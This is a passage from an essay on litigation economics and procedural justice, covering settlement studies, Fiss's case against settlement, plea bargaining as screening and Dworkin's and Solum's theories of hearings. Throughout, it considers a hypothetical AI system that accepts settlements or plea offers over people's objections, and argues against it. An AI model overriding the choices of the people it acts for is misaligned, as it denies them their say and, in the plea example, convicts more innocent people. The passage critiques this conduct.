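But a plaintiff can also see her choice as one between losses. Compared with her position before the dispute, when she still had her $100,000, the settlement leaves her $55,000 down for certain. A trial leaves her either $20,000 or $120,000 down, the same sums the defendant stands to lose. In *Lawyer and Nonlawyer Susceptibility to Framing Effects in Out‐of‐Court Civil Litigation Settlement*, Belton, Thomson and Dhami gave lawyers and other professionals a hypothetical claim, framed as a choice between gains or between losses. Both groups were much more likely to settle when the choice was between gains.

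It is hard to tell from outside whether a plaintiff refuses a settlement because she likes the gamble or because she overrates her odds. Hylton (2023), in *Mutual Optimism and Risk Preferences in Litigation*, goes further and argues that prospect theory, the psychological theory behind framing, can provide a foundation for the mutual-optimism model.

Hearing value (v) can also explain her refusal, alone or together with other causes. If her estimate of her chances is 25 points higher than his, a difference worth $25,000, and v is $20,000, either amount alone would still allow a deal. Together they come to $45,000, which is more than the two sides' combined fees, so no deal is possible.

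| Explanation | Enough to refuse $45,000 | Enough to rule out any deal |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | She puts her chance above 65% | Her estimate is over 40 points higher than his |
| Private information | She knows her chance is above 65% | A deal exists, but he can't tell how much to offer |
| Liking for risk | She values the gamble at over $15,000 more than its average | The two sides' liking for risk totals over $40,000 |
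| Hearing value | v is above $15,000 | v is above $40,000 |

Whether she loses money by refusing also depends on her fee agreement. The worked case assumes she pays $20,000 for a trial, but many injured people hire lawyers who take a share of the winnings and get nothing if the case fails. Helland, Klerman and colleagues (2017), in *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City*, found that the lawyer's share was almost always a third after expenses. Ignoring expenses, she would keep $30,000 of the $45,000 settlement but an average of $33,333 from a trial, so refusing would make financial sense even if she placed no value on being heard. Her lawyer would bear the cost, doing $20,000 of trial work for an average fee of $16,667 instead of collecting $15,000 straight away.

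### What happened to people who refused

Kiser, Asher and McShane (2008), in *Let's Not Make a Deal*, studied 2,054 California civil cases that a verdict-reporting service published between November 2002 and December 2005. Every case had ended in a trial or an arbitration award after negotiations failed, and both sides had lawyers. The researchers compared the award with the defendant's last offer and the plaintiff's last demand, and recorded a "decision error" whenever a party did no better than the proposal it had rejected.

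By this measure, plaintiffs erred in 61.2% of cases and defendants in 24.3%. In the remaining 14.5%, the award fell between the offer and the demand. The average error cost plaintiffs $43,100 and defendants $1,140,000.

These rates are close to those in three earlier samples that Kiser and colleagues summarize. Two are from the law professors Samuel Gross and Kent Syverud, in *Getting to No* (1991) and *Don't Try* (1996), and the third is from Rachlinski's *Gains, Losses and the Psychology of Litigation* (1996).

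| Study | Cases | Plaintiffs who did no better | Defendants who did no better | Mean cost to those plaintiffs | Mean cost to those defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and Syverud, 1985–86 | 529 | 61% | 25% | – | – |
| Gross and Syverud, 1990–91 | 359 | 65% | 26% | – | – |
| Rachlinski, 1981–88 | 656 | 56.1% | 23% | $27,687 | $354,900 |
| Kiser and colleagues, 2002–05 | 2,054 | 61.2% | 24.3% | $43,100 | $1,140,000 |

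The agreement among the four samples is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all come from the same California publication, which relies on lawyers to submit their results. However, the 2008 team also reviewed 554 New York trials from 2005 and found comparable rates, according to FPAmed's *Study Finds Settling Is Better Than Going to Trial*.

The type of case and tribunal predicted errors much better than the lawyers' experience or the size of their firms. Plaintiffs did no better than the offer they had refused in 64.0% of jury trials, 42.6% of trials before a judge and 28.9% of arbitrations. The rate was 44.3% in contract cases and 80.8% in medical malpractice cases.

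These findings do not fit a prediction by George Priest and Benjamin Klein (1984). They argued that if both sides forecast equally well and have equal stakes, most cases that reach trial will be close. Plaintiffs should then win about half of them, and the two sides should make mistakes equally often. But malpractice plaintiffs in the California data won only 19.5% of the time. Private information may be the reason, since a doctor often knows more than the patient about what went wrong. In Bebchuk's model, it is the defendants with strong cases who refuse to pay.

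### Bad results and bad decisions

Kiser and colleagues warn that their "decision error" is only a calculation and doesn't imply negligence. It compares the offer a plaintiff refused with a result nobody knew at the time, so the 61.2% doesn't measure how many plaintiffs chose badly.

A plaintiff who has a 39% chance of winning $100,000 and would spend $20,000 on a trial would net $19,000 on average, so on money alone the plaintiff is right to refuse an offer of $10,000. But if a large group of plaintiffs in this position all refuse, 61% of them will win nothing, and the study would count each of those refusals as an error.

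Something similar seems to have happened in California. The plaintiffs who erred had turned down an average of only $48,700. Across the whole sample, the study's figures imply an average last offer of about $112,000 and an average award of about $536,000, so plaintiffs who went to trial got about $424,000 more on average than they had refused, before legal fees. Even in malpractice cases, where four in five plaintiffs did no better than the offer, the average award was $234,800 and the average offer $31,280.

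Rachlinski's data show the same pattern. Plaintiffs' errors cost them about $15,500, averaged over all his cases. But in 23% of cases the jury awarded more than the plaintiff had last asked for, and the excess, averaged the same way, was about $81,600. He concluded that plaintiffs generally benefited from going to trial and that defendants as a group paid heavily for it.

Defendants fared better in the newer data. Plaintiffs' last demands averaged about $667,000, and defendants who refused them paid about $131,000 less on average, again before fees. Both sides could do better than the other's last proposal because the two proposals were so far apart. A settlement between them would have saved the cost of the trial, so these results don't show that the trials were worthwhile overall.

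A few very large awards account for much of these averages, so the averages are a poor guide to what a typical plaintiff should do. Someone who can't afford to lose $20,000 may be wise to turn down a gamble that pays well on average.

The error rate also leaves out some bad outcomes because it doesn't include the cost of the trial. A plaintiff who refuses $45,000, spends $20,000 on a trial and wins $50,000 counts as a success, although she ends up $15,000 worse off than if she had settled.

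Cases that settled are missing because they have no verdict to compare with the settlement. They can be very different from the cases that go to trial. *Settlement Out of Court* describes malpractice claims that closed in 1974 and 1976. Plaintiffs won 28% of the claims that went to a verdict, with an average award of $102,000. Of those who settled, 51% received something, and the average was $26,000.

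California expanded the pretrial exchange of evidence in 1957 and again in 1986, which should have made verdicts easier to predict. But the share of tried cases in which neither side erred fell from 27.2% in early 1964 to 14.0% in early 2004. Changes in the mix of cases may also explain this decline. With better information, parties may have settled the predictable cases and left the unpredictable ones for trial.

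People can also make mistakes by settling. In an attorney survey published by U.S. Courts, about 9% of litigants accepted less than they would have achieved because they couldn't afford the risk of continuing. A study of trials can't detect this error.

Newer data from New York do include settlements. Helland and colleagues used closing statements that lawyers working for a share of the winnings had to file between 2004 and 2013, whether their clients settled, went to judgment or gave up. About 84% of the cases settled. Average recoveries were almost the same in settled and litigated cases, which suggests that refusing a settlement doesn't usually lose money. But the comparison isn't conclusive, because the two groups may have had different claims.

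No study in the table measures hearing value, but Gross and Syverud interviewed 735 attorneys, and only three mentioned a desire for vindication as a reason for the trial. This is decent evidence that lawyers in ordinary damages cases rarely see vindication as the reason. It is weaker evidence about their clients, who may not have told their lawyers everything, and it doesn't cover criminal defendants, some of whom refuse a plea offer because they are innocent. The mediator Jeff Trueman reports that some attorneys whose decisions would count as errors in the 2008 study would try the same cases again, because they don't define success only in money.

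Some of the refusals were surely real mistakes. Kiser and colleagues cite an unpublished 1998 study by Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and Loftus, which found that lawyers' predictions about winning were "hardly above chance." Lawyers working for a share of the winnings were as confident as the others but won 42% of their cases, compared with 56% overall. Training may help, since the plaintiff's error rate was 48.5% when the plaintiff's lawyer was also a mediator, instead of 61.2%. But mediators may take different cases, and the mediator sample covers a much longer period.

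### What a refusal reveals

If the plaintiff's refusal is final, she values a trial at more than $45,000. So her extra confidence (worth $1,000 for each percentage point above 50%), her liking for risk and her hearing value must add up to more than $15,000. An AI system can't work out the three amounts from their total, and it can't tell whether her confidence is justified. If she is bluffing to get a better offer, it can't even infer the total. The 61.2% error rate doesn't help, because it would be the same for people who refused terrible offers and people who refused generous ones.

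To separate the explanations, the system could first ask her what she thinks her chances are and what she knows that isn't in the file. If she says 75% and has nothing to add, it could show her the evidence for 50%. If she then takes the $45,000, she probably refused because she misjudged the odds. If she still refuses, she may care about something other than the money, or she may not believe the forecast.

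The system could also test her preference by describing the same offer first as a gain of $45,000 and then as a loss of $55,000. If her answer changes with the description, neither answer is good evidence of a settled preference.

To distinguish a liking for risk from a wish to be heard, the system could ask whether she would give up the $45,000 for a coin toss that would either pay her $80,000 or cost her $20,000. If she would, she may be drawn to the gamble itself. If she wouldn't but still wants the trial, she either thinks her odds are better than even or wants the hearing.

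Suppose she accepts that her chance is 50%, has no taste for gambling and still wouldn't settle for less than $60,000. Her hearing value is then $30,000, and her refusal of $45,000 is a considered preference. An adviser could find this out in confidence, but a system with the power to override her would find that harder, because she would have a reason to name whatever figure would get her the trial.

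## What trials give to people outside the case

A trial may benefit people outside the case in ways that the plaintiff's reasons for wanting one don't capture. It can deter wrongdoing, set precedents, produce public findings of fact, check officials and provide information that helps other people settle. In a 1979 article quoted in *Three Things To Be Against ("Settlement" Not Included)* (Moffitt, 2009), William Landes and Richard Posner described courts as providing two services, resolving disputes and forming rules. Settlement resolves disputes more cheaply than a trial does, but it contributes very little to forming rules.

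### Benefits that the parties don't receive

A precedent is a ruling that later courts follow. Most precedents come from appeals, but a settlement leaves no contested decision to appeal. Suppose the plaintiff's case depends on an unclear rule about what business partners owe each other, and a ruling would save 100 later pairs of partners $1,000 each in legal advice. The ruling is worth $100,000 to them, twice what the trial costs. But the plaintiff and the defendant would get none of those savings and would spend $40,000 between them on the trial. Unless the plaintiff values a hearing, they would both rather settle. Each later pair would make the same choice, so the rule could stay unclear indefinitely.

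A trial worth e to outsiders raises total welfare when v + e is above $50,000, but e doesn't affect what the parties want. In many cases e is probably close to zero. A second ruling on the same question adds less than the first, and contradictory rulings make the law harder to follow. Even David Luban, a philosopher of law who worries about the decline of public adjudication, accepts that "too many cases will make bad law." Carrie Menkel-Meadow, a law professor and mediator, quotes him in *Whose Dispute Is It Anyway?* (1995) and suggests that there may be an optimal number of precedents, and that settling some cases could give judges time to decide the others well.

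Parties sometimes try to erase a precedent by settling during an appeal and asking the court to cancel the judgment. California's courts accepted this practice in 1992, but the US Supreme Court held in 1994 that a settlement alone doesn't justify canceling a judgment. For Menkel-Meadow, the issue to be decided is whether a judgment belongs to the parties or to the public.

Another problem with public findings of fact is that defendants will pay to prevent them. Suppose a trial would reveal that the defendant had also cheated two other people, who would then recover $30,000 from him. He would pay up to $100,000 to avoid that trial, instead of $70,000. The more the trial would help his other victims, the more he can offer the plaintiff to settle.

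Luban would therefore restrict secret settlements. Menkel-Meadow replies that plaintiffs in sexual harassment cases often want secrecy too, and that forcing parties to disclose everything would drive them to private arbitrators. She prefers to have judges scrutinize settlements that affect the public. This would protect outsiders in some class actions, but probably not in an ordinary two-party dispute, where no judge has to approve the deal.

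A trial can also expose misconduct by officials. Dervan and Edkins, a law professor and a psychologist, describe the prosecution of executives at the chip maker Broadcom over backdated stock options. Henry Samueli, a co-founder, pleaded guilty and agreed to testify against two colleagues. At the trial of one of them, William Ruehle, the judge found that prosecutors had intimidated witnesses. He dismissed the charges against both colleagues and threw out Samueli's guilty plea, saying the trial had produced no evidence that Samueli had done anything wrong. If Ruehle had also pleaded guilty, the misconduct might never have become known.

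People who settle usually have some idea of what a court would do. Moffitt says that most of the disputants he has encountered use expected court outcomes to set limits on a deal. Commercial services also publish settlement amounts, and Menkel-Meadow notes that lawyers rely on these as well as verdicts. But a settlement amount is partly a forecast of a verdict, so if nobody went to trial, lawyers would be basing their forecasts on other lawyers' forecasts.

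A machine that settled every case would still need precedents to set fair amounts, even if it no longer needed them to keep people out of court. Everyone else would need them to know what the law requires. The machine would therefore have reason to allow some trials, though not necessarily this plaintiff's. Many trials happen because people refuse decent offers, but their reasons, such as optimism or a wish to be heard, have little to do with whether their cases would be useful to others.

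### Fiss's case against settlement

The best-known defence of trials as a public good is *Against Settlement* (1984), by the Yale law professor Owen Fiss. He argues that judges, as public officials, must interpret the values in constitutions and statutes and make reality conform to them, as well as resolve disputes. He sees settlement as a way to clear dockets and thinks it should be neither encouraged nor praised. He gives four reasons, and his critics have answered each.

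His first reason is that money distorts bargaining. A poor plaintiff may be unable to gather the evidence needed to predict the result, may need cash immediately, or may be unable to pay for a trial. The defendant can also subtract her trial costs from his offer, so those costs reduce what she receives even if she settles. The defendant's own fees raise the amount he is willing to offer, but only if her threat of a trial is credible. If the defendant in the worked case knows that the plaintiff can't raise $20,000, he may offer her almost nothing.

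Issacharoff and Klonoff (2009), in *The Public Value of Settlement*, reply that the market has solved much of this problem. Wealthy law firms now represent large groups of plaintiffs, and many people complain that defendants are the ones forced to settle. Tobacco companies, which had boasted of never paying a penny over smoking injuries, settled with American states for more than $240 billion in 1997 and 1998. This is good evidence about mass claims, but weak evidence about a lone plaintiff with a $100,000 dispute.

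Menkel-Meadow replies more generally that money also buys better evidence and lawyers at trial. Fiss admits this, but points out that a judge can at least ask questions and call witnesses. Moffitt warns against comparing an ideal trial with a real settlement, or the reverse. That seems right, so the effect of inequality depends on the court and the parties.

Fiss also doubts that the people affected by a settlement have really agreed to it. A chief executive may settle a lawsuit to hide his own mistakes from shareholders. A class action may cover everyone who bought a certain food processor over ten years, and nobody can ask them all. The judge who approves such a settlement has to compare it with the judgment a trial would have produced, which is hard to predict without holding the trial.

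Issacharoff and Klonoff answer that many group members have more control than Fiss suggests. In mass cases that aren't class actions, each client must consent to a settlement in writing, and a single holdout can block a deal that others want. Members of most class actions for damages can opt out. A trial wouldn't give them more say. In a Florida tobacco case with an estimated 700,000 class members, those who weren't named as representatives played little or no part in the trial. Moffitt adds that lawyers can act against their clients' wishes in court as easily as in negotiations.

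These replies defend settlements that people chose, or could at least have escaped, so they don't support a machine that accepts offers over people's objections. Issacharoff and Klonoff themselves worry about settlements "achieved under a hammer," and Fiss doesn't want to force anyone to litigate.

The third reason concerns cases where a judgment only begins the court's work, such as desegregating a school system. If the parties settle and later disagree, the judge has no findings of fact to refer to. Fiss describes a 1920 agreement with the meatpacking industry that a judge had to reconsider in 1960, which meant working out what dangers had existed forty years earlier. He adds that judges hesitate to punish officials for breaking a mere bargain.

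But continuing oversight doesn't always require a trial, because a settlement can provide for it. When Coca-Cola settled a race discrimination suit in 2000, it paid $192.5 million and accepted a seven-member task force, which reported to the court for four years. Issacharoff and Klonoff report that the company had to follow the task force's recommendations unless a judge excused it. Oversight hardly matters in the partnership dispute, which a single payment would end.

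Fiss's last and most important reason is that peace between the parties isn't the same as justice. A school district and a group of parents might reach an agreement that leaves the schools segregated. He also imagines a worker who sues for $25,000 and an order to stop discrimination. The worker refuses a $5,000 settlement offer, then wins the order but only $1,000. The study of California trials by Kiser and colleagues would count a $1,000 award after a $5,000 offer as a "decision error," but the order could be worth far more than $4,000 to the worker's coworkers.

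Menkel-Meadow objects that this assumes the law is just. Settlements can improve on the law, as when divorcing couples agreed to share custody of their children before legislators adopted the idea. They can also include terms that courts can't order. Moffitt describes how the US Postal Service accused a band called The Postal Service of infringing its trademark. In the resulting deal, the band kept its name, promoted the mail to its fans and agreed to play at a Postal Service event.

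Delay can be unjust too. Issacharoff and Klonoff point out that many people with asbestos-related illnesses might die before a court could hear their cases. They concede that there may be no substitute for a judgment in some civil rights cases, but say these are a small part of what courts do. Civil rights suits made up 14.2% of new federal class actions in the second half of 2001 and 6.9% in the first half of 2007. Fiss had already answered this kind of argument by saying that cases aren't equal just because each has one docket number.

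Fiss doubts that anyone could sort cases in advance into routine ones to settle and important ones to try, because a case's importance depends on such things as the parties' wealth and whether the law needs clarifying. Menkel-Meadow came to agree with him in part after two months of mediating car accident claims in Los Angeles. These minor cases raised questions about insurance fraud, the racial make-up of juries and how carefully people should drive. A welfare maximizer would have to estimate e for each case. Shavell thinks deterrence is hard to estimate case by case, and e may be just as hard.

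### How a plea offer can separate the guilty from the innocent

Fiss calls settlement the civil counterpart of plea bargaining. In criminal cases, however, refusing a plea offer can itself be informative. In *Plea Bargaining and Social Welfare* (1983), the economists Gene Grossman and Michael Katz argued that a plea offer can work as a screening device, because defendants reveal what they know by accepting or refusing it. Innocent defendants have less to fear from a trial, so they are more willing to refuse.

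Suppose 80 guilty people and 20 innocent people face the same charge, which carries ten years in prison. A trial would convict 80% of the guilty and 30% of the innocent, so the average sentence from going to trial is eight years for a guilty person and three for an innocent one. If defendants care only about their average sentence, all the guilty people will accept a plea offer of six years and all the innocent people will refuse it. Any other offer between three and eight years would separate them in the same way.

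Suppose a machine decides for the defendants and picks whichever option has the lower expected sentence. It has no information about who is guilty, only that trials would convict 70 of the 100. Each defendant's expected sentence at trial is therefore seven years, so the machine accepts the six-year offer for everyone.

| | No plea offers | Defendants choose | Machine accepts for all |
|---|---|---|---|
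| Trials | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Guilty people convicted | 64 | 80 | 80 |
| Innocent people convicted | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| Total years in prison | 700 | 540 | 600 |

The machine's decisions lead to 14 more convictions of innocent people than the defendants' own choices would. The machine also does worse by its own standard, total prison time, which is 60 years higher. Each defendant had information that the machine lacked, and the machine ignored the choices that would have revealed it.

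A better forecaster could avoid some of this harm. If it correctly predicted that each innocent person had only a 30% chance of conviction, it would turn down the offer. But sometimes the evidence against an innocent person is as strong as the evidence against a guilty one, perhaps because a witness is mistaken. With an 80% chance of conviction, even a perfect forecaster that only minimized the expected sentence would take the six years. An innocent person who refused would serve two more years on average but would have a 20% chance of acquittal, while a forced plea would make a wrongful conviction certain.

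Prosecutors would probably adapt as well. Once they knew the machine's rule, they could raise the offer from six years to just under seven. They could also bring very weak cases. If the evidence gave only a 10% chance of conviction, the expected sentence would be one year, so the machine would accept an offer of eleven months. The prosecutor would get a certain conviction from a case that would probably fail in court, and nobody would test the evidence.

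### Where the screening model is weak

In the example, everyone who refuses the offer is innocent. If prosecutors and juries realized this, prosecutors would have no reason to try these people and juries would acquit them. But if refusing led to freedom, guilty people would refuse too. The sorting therefore works only if prosecutors and juries go by the evidence and ignore what a refusal reveals. It also sends innocent people to trial, and Friedman's *In Defense of Plea Bargaining* notes that there may be more of them than the courts can handle.

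*Guilt and Guilty Pleas* shows that the sorting can even be reversed, with guilty defendants going to trial and innocent ones pleading guilty, if the guilty are overconfident or like taking risks. In the example, where conviction at trial brings a ten-year sentence, guilty people who put their chance of conviction at 50% would expect five years from a trial and refuse a six-year offer. Innocent people terrified of the ten-year sentence might accept it.

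Very lenient offers fail for a different reason. In the example, an offer below three years would attract innocent people as well as guilty ones. In *Screening, Plea Bargains and the Innocent Problem*, Gazal (2004) observes that courts in common-law countries reject plea agreements only when the sentence seems far too lenient. If this practice stops prosecutors from making such offers, it may protect some innocent defendants.

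A harsher sentence after trial has the same effect as a more lenient offer. Suppose the trial sentence in the example rises from ten years to thirty while the offer stays at six. An innocent person's expected sentence at trial is now nine years, so everybody accepts the offer and it no longer separates the innocent from the guilty.

Defendants who plead guilty usually receive substantially shorter sentences than comparable people convicted at trial, according to *An Explicit Test of Plea Bargaining in the "Shadow of the Trial"*. But part of that gap reflects the chance of acquittal, so its size doesn't measure how heavily courts punish people for going to trial. If a defendant has a 70% chance of being convicted at trial and would then get ten years, a seven-year plea is 30% shorter than the trial sentence but no shorter than the average sentence from going to trial. Only a larger discount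 gives a defendant who cares about the average sentence a reason to plead guilty. A single national figure for the gap would therefore be a poor measure of the pressure on defendants unless it accounted for the strength of the cases.

### How often innocent people accept

Dervan and Edkins tested whether innocent people would plead guilty when they believed the consequences were real. They recruited 82 students at a small technical university for what was supposedly a study of problem-solving, and kept 76 in the analysis. Each student worked alongside a partner who was secretly part of the research team. In the guilty condition, the partner asked for help that the rules prohibited, and the student gave it. The researchers then accused both innocent and guilty students of cheating. A student could confess and lose the credit for taking part, or go before a review board and risk a worse penalty.

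Edkins and Dervan (2013) report that 56% of the innocent students took the deal. Guilty students were significantly more likely to take it, and the severity of the threatened penalty made no detectable difference.

Earlier experiments found fewer false admissions. Larry Gregory and colleagues asked students to imagine facing a charge of armed robbery, and 18% of the "innocent" and 83% of the "guilty" said they would accept a plea offer. In 2005, Melissa Russano and colleagues actually accused students of cheating, and 14% of the innocent and 72% of the guilty confessed when offered a deal. When the interrogator also played down the seriousness of the offence, 43% of the innocent confessed. These differences suggest that the situation strongly affects the share of innocent people who give in.

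Gazal-Ayal and Tor (2012), in *The Innocence Effect*, bring together several kinds of evidence that innocent people are significantly less likely than guilty people in a similar position to accept a plea offer that looks attractive. They argue that this lowers the rate of wrongful convictions, even compared with a system without plea bargaining. The example shows one way that could happen, with six wrongful convictions out of 70 when there are no plea offers and six out of 86 when defendants choose for themselves.

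The two findings are compatible. Dervan and Edkins show that innocent people can plead guilty in large numbers when the deal is mild, while Gazal-Ayal and Tor show that guilty people are more willing to plead guilty. We can't tell from either study how many innocent defendants plead guilty in real courts. Losing course credit is very different from going to prison, and people who only imagine being innocent may overestimate their courage. Exoneration records don't settle the question either, because people who plead guilty have a harder time clearing their names later.

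Some of the newer evidence fits the screening model. *Plea-Bargaining Law* describes two more experiments in which researchers accused students of cheating. Guilty students again pleaded guilty more often than innocent ones, and in the second experiment a higher chance of conviction made only the innocent more likely to plead guilty. But a refusal doesn't prove innocence. *Smart Agent-Based Modeling* (2023), which simulates plea decisions with language models, cites a finding that people who are unsure whether they are guilty tend to refuse plea deals as if they were innocent.

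Imperfect sorting would still protect some people. If 56% of the 20 innocent defendants in the example accepted the six-year offer, about 11 would plead guilty and about three of the other nine would lose at trial. About 14 would be wrongfully convicted, compared with 20 if the machine accepted the offer for everyone. The remaining six would go free because they could refuse it.

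## What a hearing is worth to the person heard

The worked case gave the plaintiff a hearing value, v, without explaining why being heard would be worth anything to her. People who defend hearings tend to combine three claims: hearings make results more accurate, people value being heard, and people are owed a hearing whether or not they value it. All three can be true of an ordinary trial, so they are easy to confuse, but some can be true without the others. If a machine could tell from the documents exactly what the defendant owed, a hearing would add nothing to accuracy, though the plaintiff might still want one. If she dreaded courtrooms, she wouldn't want a hearing, but she might still be owed one.

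Strictly speaking, only her wish to be heard belongs in v. If she is owed a hearing she doesn't want, that obligation adds nothing to v, and a system that only added up welfare would ignore it.

### Accuracy and its price

The best-known American test of how much procedure a person should get comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency looked at a questionnaire he had filled in and at reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, decided that he had recovered, and stopped the payments. He could have had an oral hearing afterwards, with back pay if he won, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing first. The Court weighed three factors and ruled against him:

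- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure would wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of extra safeguards
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that extra safeguards would require

Because Eldridge would get back pay if he won, his interest was in having an uninterrupted income. The Court thought this less pressing than the interest of people on welfare, who must be poor to qualify. In 1970 it had required a hearing before welfare benefits could be stopped. It also thought talking to claimants would seldom improve decisions based on doctors' written reports. Earlier hearings would be expensive, partly because ineligible people would keep their benefits while they waited, and the money might be taken from deserving claimants.

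The two sides disagreed widely about the risk of error. Among people who appealed after the agency had reconsidered their cases, 58.6% won. But only 12.2% of all denials were eventually reversed, about three-quarters of them at the reconsideration stage, which took a median of two months. The remaining reversals, 3.3% of denials, took more than a year. The Court gave these figures limited weight because claimants could submit new evidence at any stage, so a reversal didn't prove that the first decision had been careless.

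Such a test can work against hearings. If a hearing costs $500 and prevents one error in every 30 cases, each prevented error costs $15,000. On a pure cost-benefit view, the hearing is worthwhile only if an error does more harm than that. The harm is hard to judge from averages. Justice Brennan noted in dissent that after Eldridge lost his benefits, a lender foreclosed on his home, and Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

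*Mathews* gives less support to overriding the plaintiff than this arithmetic suggests, because the dispute was about when Eldridge had to get a hearing. The Court repeated that a person must have "some form of hearing" before finally losing property. Eldridge could still have his hearing later, but a settlement imposed by a machine would permanently end the plaintiff's claim.

A forced settlement is also inaccurate. Suppose the defendant owes either the full $100,000 or nothing, half of all claims like hers are valid, and courts decide four in five of them correctly. Her chance of winning is then 50%, as both sides estimate. A trial would be wrong by $100,000 one time in five, for an average error of $20,000. A forced payment of $45,000 would be wrong every time, by $55,000 if he owes her the money and by $45,000 if he doesn't, for an average error of $50,000. People who agree to a compromise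 accept that error, but she hasn't agreed to one.

It isn't obvious how to weigh a $30,000 reduction in error against the $50,000 cost of a trial. Apart from any effect on deterrence, a wrong award moves money between the parties and leaves the total unchanged. If errors matter for some other reason, a test that counts costs and benefits will miss it. The law professor Jerry Mashaw made a broader complaint of this kind about *Mathews* in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, arguing that the Court had concentrated on technique when it should have considered the different theories of value behind the right to due process. The value most often said to be missing is dignity, but defenders of hearings have to explain what dignity requires.

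### The injustice in a wrong result

People have a right not to be convicted of crimes they didn't commit. In *A Matter of Principle*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1985) asks whether a society violates that right by using juries of 12 instead of 25. The larger juries might be slightly more accurate, but trials would take longer and cost much more. By keeping juries of 12, a society accepts that it will convict some innocent people whom a larger jury would have acquitted.

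Dworkin imagines a society that never knowingly convicts an innocent person but chooses all its procedures by comparing costs and benefits. He thinks this society is morally inconsistent, and his argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of harm. Bare harm is the pain, frustration or loss of liberty that a punishment causes, whether or not the punishment is just. Moral harm is the further injury a person suffers because the punishment is unjust, even if nobody ever discovers the mistake.

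Bare harm and moral harm can differ greatly in size. If a community executes a sick old man for a treason he didn't commit, the bare harm may be small because he had little life left, but the moral harm is great. Someone who added up pleasures, pains and satisfied preferences would count only the bare harm. According to Dworkin, they would miss the moral harm even if they included people's preference that nobody suffer injustice, because the injustice would be just as bad if few people cared. A society that refuses on principle to frame innocent people must believe in moral harm, so it can't reasonably treat the moral harm of an accidental conviction as zero.

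One might doubt that an injury nobody notices harms anyone. Dworkin replies that his argument needs only the weaker claim that the world is worse when an innocent person is convicted. A strict welfarist would reject this claim too, since nobody's well-being has changed.

None of this gives anyone a right to the most accurate procedure possible. If avoiding moral harm always came first, a society couldn't spend money on improving its roads while more money could make its trials any more accurate. People also accept some risk of injustice for fairly ordinary gains when they trust friends and sign contracts. Dworkin also thinks framing someone is worse than convicting him by mistake, because it involves a lie and singles him out.

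He concludes that people have a right to procedures that give the risk of moral harm its proper weight. They also have a right to have that weight be consistent with the rest of the law, so that a court can't treat injustice as trivial in one kind of case and grave in another. He extends both rights to civil cases, where someone might have to pay for an accident although he wasn't driving. On this view, the U.S. Supreme Court may have reached the right result in *Mathews*, but it made a mistake if it counted only the bare harm to people who wrongly lost their benefits.

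The plaintiff therefore can't use Dworkin's argument to demand a full trial, since a cheaper procedure could give moral harm its proper weight. But his account of fair play helps her. He says that a government may adopt a risky procedure if it does so openly, in advance, and in a way that treats everyone as equals, and that applying the procedure to a particular person later isn't a new decision that needs its own justification. A published rule that sends all claims under $150,000 to a short hearing could meet this standard. If a machine picked out one plaintiff because it rated her trial wasteful, that would look more like a new decision to her disadvantage. Publishing the machine's formula would help, but people would still find it hard to tell in advance what risk they were accepting.

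Dworkin is less sure that a hearing matters apart from accuracy. The constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe suggests that treating someone as a person, rather than a thing, means at least consulting her about what happens to her. Dworkin objects that such language states a conclusion without arguing for it. If people just dislike faceless decisions, that is bare harm, which any decent utilitarian would count. Yet he admits that one example troubles him. If the state punishes a man without trial, and we are absolutely certain that he is guilty, there was no risk of error, but he still seems to have suffered an injustice. Dworkin leaves open what the injustice is.

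### Being bound by a decision that seems wrong

In *Procedural Justice*, the legal theorist Lawrence Solum (2004) raises the "hard question" of why litigants should regard themselves as bound by a judgment when they have good reason to think they should have won. Every affordable legal system makes mistakes, so some litigants will be in this position. The accuracy of the result can't be the reason, because they believe it is wrong. A feeling of satisfaction can't be the reason either, since a feeling doesn't give a court rightful authority.

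Solum argues that a final judgment is a legitimate source of obligation only if the people it binds had a right to take part. A litigant who was shut out can always object that the court never considered some fact or argument of hers. If she had the chance to raise it and chose not to, she has much less to complain about. Solum compares this to legislation. A benevolent dictator might make excellent laws, even the ones citizens would have voted for, but the citizens would still have reason to deny his authority.

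Solum tests the idea with a secret court that never makes a mistake. The defendant can't attend, speak or submit anything in writing, and if the court convicts him, he knows he is guilty. Solum still judges this unfair. He also imagines a competent adult being sued over a debt. The judge won't let the man take part and appoints a guardian to act for him. The guardian makes good decisions, and the man is happy to spend his time elsewhere, but he loses because of a mistake. Solum thinks the man would have good reason to deny the court's authority.

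The guardian closely resembles a machine that conducts the plaintiff's case without her consent. A defender of the machine might say that it represents her interests perfectly. Solum considers a similar argument, inspired by Owen Fiss, that people have a right to have their interests represented but no right to take part. He replies that interests matter only because they belong to individuals, who define their own interests and speak for themselves. This reply is persuasive in the plaintiff's case because her interests include something that only she can report.

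Another objection is that reasonable people might agree, before any dispute arose, to give up hearings that cost more than they achieved. Solum answers that they would if we assume they care only about money, but not if we assume they care most about having reasons to accept mistaken judgments. That is a fair reply, but someone who doesn't share the second concern can still reject his conclusion. Solum also concedes that his thought experiments may not produce the same intuitions in everyone.

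Solum defends a modest right to notice and an equal, meaningful opportunity to present relevant evidence and arguments, or to have a representative do so when this is impracticable. High costs can justify a less accurate procedure, but not dropping this minimum where it is practicable. He argues that *Mathews* is consistent with his view because the Court insisted on some form of hearing before a final loss.

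The right is also optional, so two people who settle willingly have waived it. A machine that accepted an offer over the plaintiff's objection would violate it. An arbitrator who listened to both sides for two hours and then made a binding decision could satisfy it without anything close to a full trial, but only if the arbitrator considered what the plaintiff said. Solum compares participation that can't affect the result to a wheel that turns without moving anything else.

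Dignity plays a supporting part in his theory. He argues that it can't create a right to take part, because excluding someone from a meeting insults her only if she was entitled to attend. Jeremy Waldron gives dignity a larger role. According to *Thinking About the Rule of Law*, Law & Liberty's review of his collected essays, he holds that procedure matters to the rule of law at least as much as substance. In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, he contrasts applying a rule to a person with deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house. A person has her own view of how the rule applies to her, and officials pay attention to that view by giving her a hearing.

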